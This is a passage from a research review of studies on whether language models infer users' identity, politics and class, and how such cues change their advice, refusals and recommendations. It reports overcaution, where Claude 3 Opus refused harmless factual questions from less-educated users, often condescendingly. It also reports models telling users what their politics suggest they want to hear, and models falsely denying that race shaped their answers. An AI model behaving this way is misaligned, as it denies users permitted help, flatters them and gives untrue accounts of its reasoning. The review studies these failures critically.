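Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models held information about users that their answers did not reveal. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from a model's internal activations, on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes generally beat both simple strategies in some of the models' later layers, so the activations contained a little information about the users. When the probes had to choose between two groups of equal size, the best scores were around 70, where guessing would give about 50. With all the groups included and weighted equally, the best scores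 were around 40. Because the probes and the direct questions used different models, the results cannot show whether Kimi's activations contained more information than its answers revealed. Other researchers' probes have identified users' groups far more accurately, but from synthetic conversations.

Some models barely use indirect cues about a user's race. When Tonneau and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B no identity cue, it guessed "white" for nearly everyone. It mostly did the same when given a conversation history, a dialect or a name, and reliably changed its answer only when the prompt stated the user's race. In a mostly white sample, guessing "white" for everyone would be fairly accurate without distinguishing between users.

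### Why the results differ

The amount of text is one obvious difference. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people stated such facts outright and had Llama 3.3 70B, an older model than Kimi, guess all three from the remaining messages. Their figures for each group imply that the model guessed country correctly for 81% of users, gender for 76% and age bracket for 52%. Always choosing the most common answer would have been correct for 43%, 66% and 40%, respectively.

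So, at least for age, a weaker model with months of conversation could do what a stronger model with one conversation could not. The two studies' results for gender are closer than they look, since Llama beat the simple strategy by about ten percentage points and Kimi by about nine. This comparison is rough because the populations and answer options differ, but it suggests that long histories do not make gender obvious.

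Zaman and Garimella also found that most of the information about gender and country was available in the first 5% of a history. Part of that speed may come from the model guessing male by default, which would make it right about every man from the first message. It typically needed 5% of a man's history to settle on the correct answer, but 20% of a woman's.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the writer was a man and fluent English as a sign that the writer was American. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. If a chatbot adapted its answers to guesses like these, a woman who asked about software would get the answers it gives men.

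How much a model can infer depends as much on what people write about as on how much they write. The Reddit comments came from forums chosen for their personal content, whereas about 60% of the PRISM conversations followed an instruction to discuss the participant's values or something controversial. A conversation about abortion can easily contain nothing about the writer's marriage or schooling. People who seek emotional support reveal more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes per conversation from 240 synthetic conversations about mental health. Its first guess was right for 80.4% of the demographic and socioeconomic attributes. Real conversations may be less revealing than synthetic ones, but someone who explains why they can't sleep will usually mention a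 job, a partner or a child.

Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of content more directly. They split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tested whether their system could match them. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it correctly matched the profiles of 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

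Search tools partly explain how models can name people, though less than they once did. An agent could identify the scientists by finding their papers, because they had described research that they had also published. Fable 5.2 didn't need to search to identify writers it already knew. Neither search nor prior knowledge of the writer helps with a typical chatbot user, because no web page states the class or ethnicity of an unnamed person asking about a deposit.

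Base rates, meaning how common each answer is to begin with, affect both kinds of test. Suppose a system tries to match anonymous accounts to a list of known people, and only some of the accounts belong to anyone on the list. Lermen and colleagues express the share of its matches that are correct as

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*N*)

where π is the share of accounts that belong to someone on the list. *T* is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, *F* the share that it matches to the wrong person, and *N* the share of the remaining accounts for which it names someone anyway. Take an invented system with *T* at 50% and both kinds of error at 5%. If every account has a match, 91% of the names it gives are right. If only one account in ten has a match, 50% are. A system can compensate by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues calculated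 that theirs could keep its precision at 90% even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of the people who could be found.

When a model guesses a user's group, base rates can mask what it has learned from the text. In the earlier example, five weak cues raised the probability that a user was over sixty only from 10% to 22%. A model in that position would do no better than always guessing the most common group, but the change in probability could still affect its answer. Kimi's results therefore show that it is bad at naming people's groups from one conversation, but they do not rule out that weak evidence about those groups influences what it writes.

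Finally, the studies allowed different amounts of reasoning. To save computing costs, Neplenbroek and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. Extra reasoning helps most when a model has a little information about the writer. Desai and colleagues found that it raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit users whom the model rated as slightly familiar, while accuracy on very familiar users stayed close to 90% however much the model reasoned. Kimi might have done better with thinking turned on. But in all these tests the model was told to work out who was writing, and a chatbot answering a question about a deposit is not. A model's best guess about the tenant when told to make one may be a poor guide to what it infers without being told.

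### Political leaning

There is less evidence on politics. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, only about one message in 200 contained a political view, so a model would usually have to rely on indirect signs. They asked 212 of their Indian participants how they had voted in the 2024 general election and had Llama 3.3 70B guess each person's vote from their ChatGPT history. It scored 0.52 on weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of each group's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. It scored 0.46 from the same people's Google searches and 0.29 from the YouTube videos they had watched.

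The score of 0.52 is hard to judge because Zaman and Garimella don't report what a model would score on voting by always choosing the most common answer. On this measure, that score would be 2*p*²/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of people who gave that answer. If 65% of the participants had voted for the same party, it would be 0.51, so the result may reflect real inference or very little. However, scores were higher for conversations than for searches and videos, which suggests that conversations contain some political information.

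Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to infer political stance and other attributes from conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. For Gemma, scores across all the attributes generally stayed below 30 out of 100. About three-quarters of the conversations opened with a prompt the researchers supplied, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry. In those conversations, people could not reveal their politics through their choice of subject, which may be the best clue in real use.

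### Social class

These studies measured education, income and occupation, which are parts of class, but none measured class itself. Their results vary widely. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 71.6% of occupations, 67.8% of education levels and 62.5% of incomes, its lowest score among the eight attributes. The income figure is based on only 40 people, so the true rate could easily be fifteen points higher or lower.

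With full ChatGPT histories from the 212 Indian users, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.78 for education and 0.56 for monthly income. These scores also lack a baseline, and always naming one level of education would score 0.78 if 85% of the participants had reached it. Long histories could still be expected to reveal education. Work and study accounted for a quarter of the personal information that Zaman and Garimella found in people's messages, and someone who brings a chatbot their university coursework largely reveals their education. Income was easier to infer from Google searches, at 0.62, perhaps because people search for things they intend to buy.

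Kimi's guesses about education from single conversations were no better than random. It scored 33.0, while always choosing the most common level would have scored 59.7, so it misjudged at least 45% of the conversations in the largest education group. A chatbot that adjusted its explanations to guesses this poor would often choose the wrong level. But the same model was fairly good at judging English proficiency, and it could give a less thorough answer to a badly spelled question without guessing the writer's education.

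## Experiments in which the user states who they are

What a model knows about a user threatens impartiality only if it changes the answer. The most direct way to check is a swap test with a stated cue, in which experimenters keep the question fixed and vary a short biography or label placed before it, such as "I am a retired teacher". This shows what a model does once it has a fact about the user, but gives little evidence of whether it would have guessed that fact. Kimi K2.6 was no better than random at guessing education from one conversation, so a difference in answers that appears when users state their education may be much smaller among users who never mention it. However, the model doesn't need to guess when stored memory or an operator's instructions state the fact, as they can.

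### Education, English and country

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers to some users than to others. The models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 school science questions from SciQ. Each question was multiple choice and had the same right answer for every user. The models were also given user biographies that varied in education, English proficiency and country. One user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling and described his love of fishing in broken English.

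On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less-educated users and for non-native speakers than they were with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Its refusal rate stayed close to the rate with no biography when users had only one of these traits, at 3.01% for less-educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. The other two models refused fewer than 2% of questions from any group.

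Some of the refusals withheld harmless facts. When the biography described a less-educated Russian user, Claude declined to say which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. When the question came without a biography, Claude correctly answered "nuclear". The researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less-educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

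In several of these replies, Claude answered as if it were the person in the biography, complaining in dialect about its own lack of schooling. It may have read the biography as a part to play, so some of the wrong answers may have come from confusion about who was speaking rather than a judgement about what the user deserved. Alexei's biography also combines two cues, because it states his education and shows his English.

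A follow-up experiment tested the effect of education separately. It used pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies that differed only in education, for one American and one Iranian user. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
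| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's score on the science questions fell by 25 points when the Iranian user had little education, so broken English cannot explain the whole effect. Part of the fall comes from refusals, which count as incorrect answers. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. Llama did worse on science with any biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less-educated one. This suggests that the extra text distracted it, regardless of the content.

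Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results. The wording of the biographies also affected Claude's scores. With biographies adapted from real students' web pages, Claude scored 91% to 93% on SciQ for highly educated Iranians, a little below the 94.8% in the table.

The study built on a test by Perez and colleagues (2022), who labelled users "very educated" or "very uneducated" and found that models endorsed more misconceptions when talking to the "very uneducated" users. One proposed explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that models learn from human ratings, and raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistakes.

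Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, and its refusal rates are weak evidence about Anthropic's current models. Some newer related research uses different cues. For example, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found in *Lost in Translation* that 34 open-weight models gave lower-quality answers to less fluent prompts, but the users revealed their fluency through their wording instead of stating it.

### Equal access, different tone

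*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, February 2026), an audit of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, found no refusals for any group across 30 requests for career advice. Each request opened with one of eight identities, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", which combined age, sex and whether the user was born in the United States. This does not conflict with Claude's refusals in 2024, because the audit used different models, left out education and its requests were deliberately uncontroversial. The topics Claude avoided included weapons, drugs and reproductive anatomy.

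The audit did find differences in tone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger American-born men than with older American-born women, and Llama was less positive toward older immigrant women than toward younger immigrant men. These findings are weak, partly because the hedging difference is at most half a word in an answer of about 150 words. The researchers also compared 28 pairs of identities for each model and measure without correcting for the number of tests. For hedging and positivity, that makes 112 comparisons across the two models. If identity had no effect, five or six of these should still fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the paper's lists of the largest differences contain three that do.

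### Stated politics

The evidence is much stronger for politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces the research to Perez and colleagues, who found that models tend to give the answer a user prefers and that training on human ratings can make this worse. Sharma and colleagues (2023) then found that AI assistants also adapted free-form answers to users' stated views. Raters tend to prefer answers they agree with, so a model trained to earn high ratings learns to agree with users.

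Recent models still give different political answers to liberal and conservative users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed user biographies before questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Their 2,700 profiles combined political ideology with race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, the average answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The gaps for six open-weight models ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. By a standard measure, ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in answers, depending on the model, and no other trait explained more than 2%. The experiment did not measure whether race or education changed the quality of the answers.

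A single sentence stating the user's politics can greatly change a model's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 opinion-poll questions that divide American voters. When the prompt didn't state the user's politics, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". Identifying the user as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%, probably because the answers already leaned that way and had little room to move.

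Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when the asker had no label and 87% of the time when the asker was labelled progressive. Most described the unlabelled asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. So the blind baseline may already reflect a guess about the user's politics, just as it reflected a guess about race in the models that assumed nearly everyone was white.

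A description of the user can affect a model's answer more than the opinion the user states. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with descriptions of nine types of American voter and, separately, with opinions that mentioned no group. The models most responsive to the descriptions were generally the least responsive to the opinions. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning descriptions, but they moved slightly away from a stated opinion. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi K2.5's answer moved 6.9 points to the right, toward the stereotype of the group and away from the user's stated view.

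### Whether labels exaggerate the effect

People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot as conservative Republicans. Someone who does may seem to be asking for a conservative answer, so a model that gives one could simply be treating the introduction as an instruction. Fu and colleagues made this more likely by telling the model in the prompt that it was preparing an analysis for the user whose background followed.

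Törnberg and Schimmel think the shift cannot be explained entirely by models reading the label as an instruction. The models that leaned furthest left without a label shifted most to the right with the conservative one, whereas they would expect a model committed to left-wing answers to resist. But models that simply played a conservative would produce the same pattern, because they would all end up in roughly the same place and those that started furthest left would have to move the most. The other labels are more informative. Introducing the asker as a university researcher hardly changed the answers, so models were not reacting to just any introduction. Introducing them as a researcher from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, moved the answers in the same direction as the party label, but less. A think-tank affiliation is harder to read as a request for conservative content,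 so this result suggests that the effect is real and that blunt labels enlarge it.

For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. Instead of labeling themselves, users revealed their views gradually over several messages, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

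GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers on abortion. Its average score was 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma 4 never took a position. Models therefore respond to users' politics even when users don't name a party, although the scripted conversations were still more narrowly focused than most real ones.

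Experiments that use a one-line label could also understate how far a model leans toward the user in a long exchange. In an additional analysis of the replies to the users' opening statements, DeepSeek's replies leaned further toward the user with each successive statement. Its reply to the first statement moved by 0.35 points for each step along the five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and its reply to the fourth moved by 1.08 points.

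The choice of topics helps separate acceptable adaptation from partiality. All six systems adjusted their opinion of pineapple on pizza to suit the user, which harms nobody. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user essentially the same answer. The exception was Grok 4.3, which accommodated climate sceptics. Abortion is the troubling case because GPT-5.5 presented different positions as its own view to different users. A chatbot could reasonably address a conservative user's particular concerns at greater length without changing its stated position.

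After the abortion questions, the users asked about gun control, which they had not mentioned before. Only Grok's answers changed with the politics the users had revealed. The other systems could place users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal when asked, but their agreement with a stated opinion did not extend to the opinions that usually accompany it.

### Recommendations, and whether models admit the influence

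Users who ask for recommendations may want their identity to count. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models from that year about 120,000 requests for universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests included a sentence such as "keep in mind, I am Black". The researchers then looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

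Stating a race changed the recommendations substantially, except for white users. When GPT-4o acknowledged having considered race, the universities it recommended to Black users were 28% Black on average, compared with 9% when the request gave no identity. The universities it recommended to white users were about 79% white, compared with 78% when the request gave no identity. Withholding race from the model would therefore give everyone recommendations similar to those white users already get.

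A Black student who asks a model to keep their race in mind may well want to hear about historically Black universities, and leaving them out would serve that student worse. But the models also narrowed users' choices. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. The models' explanations also emphasised science and technology programmes for Asian users and agricultural programmes for Black users. Adapting to what a user asks for is defensible, but these users did not ask for a narrower choice of neighbourhoods or a guess about their careers.

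Kantharuban and colleagues then had the users ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models usually answered yes when a user who was not white had stated their race, but almost never when the user was white or the request only implied the user's race. Denials to white users were often accurate, since their recommendations hardly changed, but denials to other users were unreliable. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had played a part, the neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users were still 17% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no identity. An admission is not strong evidence of self-knowledge either, because a model can base its answer on the user's mention of race and the historically Black universities in the list.

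### Discarding what a person reports

A chatbot also has to decide how much to believe what people tell it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. The person described was another participant, not the user, so the results apply to users only by analogy, but the experiment can distinguish a model that ignores a description from one that never received it.

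In the game, one urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue. A participant draws a chip from one of them and reports its colour, and the model states the probability that the report is true. A model that answers 0.5 is treating the report as uninformative. The reports were true 80% of the time, whoever made them.

With its reasoning effort set high, GPT-5.6 Luna chose exactly 0.5 for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it chose another value, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 on average against 0.81. The average trust over all sessions was therefore:

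Black participants: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69

White participants: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

Overall, the model gave Black participants' reports less weight, but an auditor who excluded the cases in which it declined to judge would conclude that it slightly favoured these participants.

Not every model showed this pattern. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra discarded more reports from white participants. In 66% of sessions with Black participants and 41% of sessions with white participants, a safety filter blocked the request before Claude Fable 5.1 could answer.

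The models often justified discarding a report by saying they had not considered the person's race, but the blind baseline contradicts this. In the paper's starkest comparison, the model discarded 13% of reports from a participant with no description, 17% from a white schoolboy and 77% from a Black schoolboy. These figures would have been about the same if the model had given the description no weight. Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant did not restore the baseline. With low reasoning effort, it then discarded 63% to 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description.

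Giving the model feedback worked better. When the game lasted twelve rounds and the model was told after each one whether the report had been true, the difference between its trust in Black and white participants fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations tested. But a chatbot advising a tenant about a deposit is rarely told whether the tenant's account was true.

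## Experiments in which identity is only implied

Few users introduce themselves as Black, retired or conservative, but how they write and what they talk about can suggest who they are. Experiments with implied cues are therefore closer to ordinary use than experiments that state the user's identity. They are also harder to interpret, because replacing one dialect or conversation with another changes the text in many ways at once.

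### What models associate with a dialect

The best-known research on dialect tests how a model judges people, not how it helps users. It adapts the "matched guise" method from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

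The researchers tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the top five adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". Developers had trained both models on human feedback, which seems to have improved their descriptions of African Americans without changing their associations with the dialect.

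The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. Models linked African American English with jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% of the time for standard English.

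These percentages combine the paired tweets with a second set in which the tweets in the two dialects had different meanings, so topic may have contributed to the gaps. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results overall. The verdicts were also only comparisons between the probabilities of words such as "acquitted" and "convicted". The test did not include the option of refusing to give a verdict, even though a tweet about bad dreams is no basis for convicting anyone.

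*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports similar associations in ten newer models. The researchers paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions. They presented each pair to the model as the work of two writers and asked it to divide adjectives between them or make decisions about them, such as recommending which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. The decision score is the share of decisions that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, which means it gave the dialect writer the less educated role more than 95% of the time.

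Bui and colleagues checked whether models were only reacting to text that looked wrong. They randomly altered about half of the words in the standard German texts, and models still judged dialect more harshly than the altered text on every trait except friendliness, though not all of these differences were significant. The bias varied little with the subject of the text. In all 22 cases where a larger and a smaller model of the same family made significantly different decisions about the dialect texts, the larger model was more biased.

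The scores measure how consistently a model prefers one writer, but they show little about how strong the preference is. The model had to give each writer a different job, so even a slight preference could produce a score close to 1 if it was always for the same writer.

### Judging writers together or separately

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested the effect of comparison directly. Three models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, scoring them from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models saw each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other. The researchers measured the gap between the two versions with Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

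When the models rated tweets separately, all three considered the standard English versions more articulate, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of about 0.6 to 0.7, but many of the gaps on other traits were small. When the models saw the two versions together, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average, and the gaps also grew on most traits for Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model. Cohen's *d* can rise just because ratings become more consistent, but the average absolute difference between paired ratings generally rose too, so the gaps probably did widen. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

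An employer's model that ranks applicants by their cover letters makes such a comparison, but a chatbot helping one tenant at a time does not. So the separate ratings are the better guide to first-person fairness, and they suggest a smaller problem than the German scores do.

The studies conflict on whether naming a group increases bias. In the German decision task, the bias differed significantly between named and demonstrated dialects in 52 of 60 comparisons, and in 88% of these it was greater when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found that labels increased the bias of two models when tweets appeared together, but reduced it in two models when tweets appeared separately. In the earlier study, naming African Americans produced praise. One likely reason is that developers train models not to insult races but pay less attention to dialects. The German prompts that named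 a dialect also gave the model only the label, so it had little else to base a forced choice on.

Negative associations do not necessarily lead to worse help. Kantharuban and colleagues compared the two American dialects and found no significant difference in the universities and neighbourhoods that models recommended, according to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). OLMo-2's advice, described earlier, also favoured different dialects on different tasks.

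### Real conversations before a factual question

Kearney and colleagues tested the user's earlier messages, a cue present in almost any long chat. They placed each of 8,011 conversations before each of more than 500 questions about health, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The conversations came from PRISM, the dataset that Neplenbroek and colleagues used to test whether a model could name users' groups. The questions gave all the relevant details, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. One asked whether someone with a two-day headache should go to the doctor, and another whether a landlord in Seattle could raise the rent without notice.

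For each yes-or-no question, the researchers calculated the probability that Llama 3 70B or Qwen3 32B would answer "yes". They called a question sensitive to an identity if this probability differed significantly between users with that identity and a reference group, such as men or white users. About 5% of questions would count as sensitive by chance. In some domains, more than 50% were sensitive for Black users compared with white users and for women compared with men.

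The researchers also looked for differences that went in the same direction across all the questions in a domain. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older users were less likely than younger ones to be advised to see a doctor. Non-white users received lower salary suggestions than white users, but the largest salary gap in the study was just over $400.

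Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of this experiment with three other models, including the more recent Qwen3.6 27B. They used 50 questions from each domain and added a second dataset of 26,521 conversations. They also found significant differences between groups in 108 of 240 comparisons, but the differences were small. The most distinct groups differed by at most $571 in suggested salary and, on yes-or-no questions, by at most 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions in 50. Differences between individual conversations were far larger, up to $20,000 in suggested salary and 50 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers.

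### Why both findings can be true

The two studies had similar results for salaries. Both recorded the figure the model gave, and the gaps of $400 and $571 are each less than 1% of a $70,000 salary. The studies appear to conflict on the yes-or-no questions, where one counted significant differences and the other measured how large the differences were.

With enough users, a very small difference is significant. Suppose that a model's probability of answering "yes" varies from user to user with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that a study has 700 men and 700 women. The standard error of the difference between their averages is then

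5 × √(1/700 + 1/700) ≈ 0.27 percentage points

A gap of more than about 0.5 percentage points will usually count as significant. For example, if the average probability is 70.0% for men and 70.6% for women, Kearney and colleagues would count the question as sensitive to gender. These percentages are invented, but the scale is realistic because PRISM has about 1,400 participants.

In this example, a model that always gives its most probable answer would say "yes" at both average probabilities. Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded answers generated this way, so a shift affected their results only if it moved the probability across 50%. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random would be more sensitive, but the shift would still change the answer for only about six women in a thousand. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain.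 Small shifts are most likely to change the answers to such questions, so Kearney and colleagues' results may overstate how often identity matters for questions with clearer answers.

The figure of 2.5 questions in 50 has the opposite weakness, because the number of questions with a gap may be well above 2.5. Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the questions in a domain before comparing groups. If a model said "yes" more often to women on ten questions and more often to men on ten others, the averages could be identical. Similarly, a group gap of zero can hide large differences between individual answers.

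The direction of the differences also varies. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary suggestions for older users, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users, although both studies used PRISM. Within Kearney and colleagues' study, Llama and Qwen tended to favour opposite groups on legal questions, with a correlation of −0.52 between their biases, but their biases mostly agreed on medical and political questions. Conversation history clearly affects the answers, but these results do not show that all models share a prejudice against particular groups.

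### Topic as the main influence

To find out what influenced the answers, Neplenbroek and colleagues used regression to predict each model's advice from the user's demographics and many features of the conversation, such as emotion, politeness, reading difficulty and topic. Topic was generally the best predictor. In the second dataset, the regression accounted for 77.5% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's salary suggestions. Conversations about luxury travel raised the suggestions, while those about tight budgets or job search lowered them.

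These effects are probably causal, because most conversations in that dataset opened with a prompt that the dataset's creators had assigned at random. A difference between those topics is therefore unlikely to arise from different kinds of people choosing them.

Many of the effects make little sense as advice. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Talking about abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable. Mentioning the plot of *1984* made political answers more liberal.

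Comparing pairs of PRISM users shows how much topic and group each affected the salaries that Gemma 3 12B suggested. The table gives the average difference in suggested salary between the two users in a pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic received suggestions that differed by about $1,500 on average. Discussing different topics added $173 to $184 to this gap, while belonging to different groups added only $3 to $14. PRISM's topics are broad, with only 22 named categories, so much of the $1,500 may come from narrower subjects, wording or the chatbot's earlier replies.

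Groups can receive different answers on average because they talk about different topics, as the earlier job-search calculation showed. In PRISM, younger people discussed job search more often, which is consistent with the slightly lower salaries suggested to them. Women and non-binary people received more liberal answers on average, and they talked more about gender and LGBTQ identity, a subject that led to more liberal answers.

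It is less clear how much of the overall gap comes from topic. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to the regressions, the influence of the demographic features fell by an average of 14%. Their results for individual models and domains imply an average fall of about 7% in PRISM, where people could choose their topics fairly freely, and about 21% in the second dataset, where topics were randomly assigned. If topic were standing in for group membership, the fall should have been larger in PRISM, because randomly assigned topics reveal little about the user. Some of the fall may reflect how this type of regression divides influence among many predictors. There is strong evidence that topic affects advice, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for most of the differences between groups.

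### Social class without a label

Class could affect answers in the same indirect way. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people from different socioeconomic backgrounds and collected 6,482 of their prompts to language models. How often people used the models, what they used them for and which topics they raised varied with socioeconomic background. People of lower status used more concrete language and were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you". A model could respond to any of these habits without estimating the person's class.

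Neplenbroek and colleagues included politeness and concreteness in their regressions because of this research, and politeness was among the more important predictors after topic. Advice still differed less between education levels than between most other kinds of group, which is mildly reassuring. But education is only one part of class, and neither dataset recorded income.

The experiments also left out what may be the most important signal, which is how users word their questions. Every conversation ended with the same question in the same words, so only the earlier messages could reveal anything about the user. In real use, someone with little schooling may describe a symptom or a dispute differently from a lawyer. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could add further bias.

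### Politics implied by a few opinions

A user's views on particular issues can also imply their politics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. The opinions were about abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, and did not mention a party. The researchers stored them either in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a settings page where users can describe themselves. They then asked eight questions in new conversations and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions.

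The answers generally followed the implied politics. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security to the user whose custom instructions contained Republican opinions, and automatic voter registration and clean energy to the user whose instructions contained Democratic ones. When asked for three ways to improve the world, it again suggested border security to the Republican user. Its choice of recent news and scientific developments showed no clear political pattern.

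The study is small and relies mainly on the researchers' reading of the answers. They also calculated word overlap, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.24 between the users with Republican and Democratic memories, and 0.23 between two versions of the Republican user, one using memory and the other custom instructions. By this measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than changing where ChatGPT stored them. The researchers asked most questions only once in each condition, so they could not measure how much the answers would have varied if they had repeated a question under the same condition.

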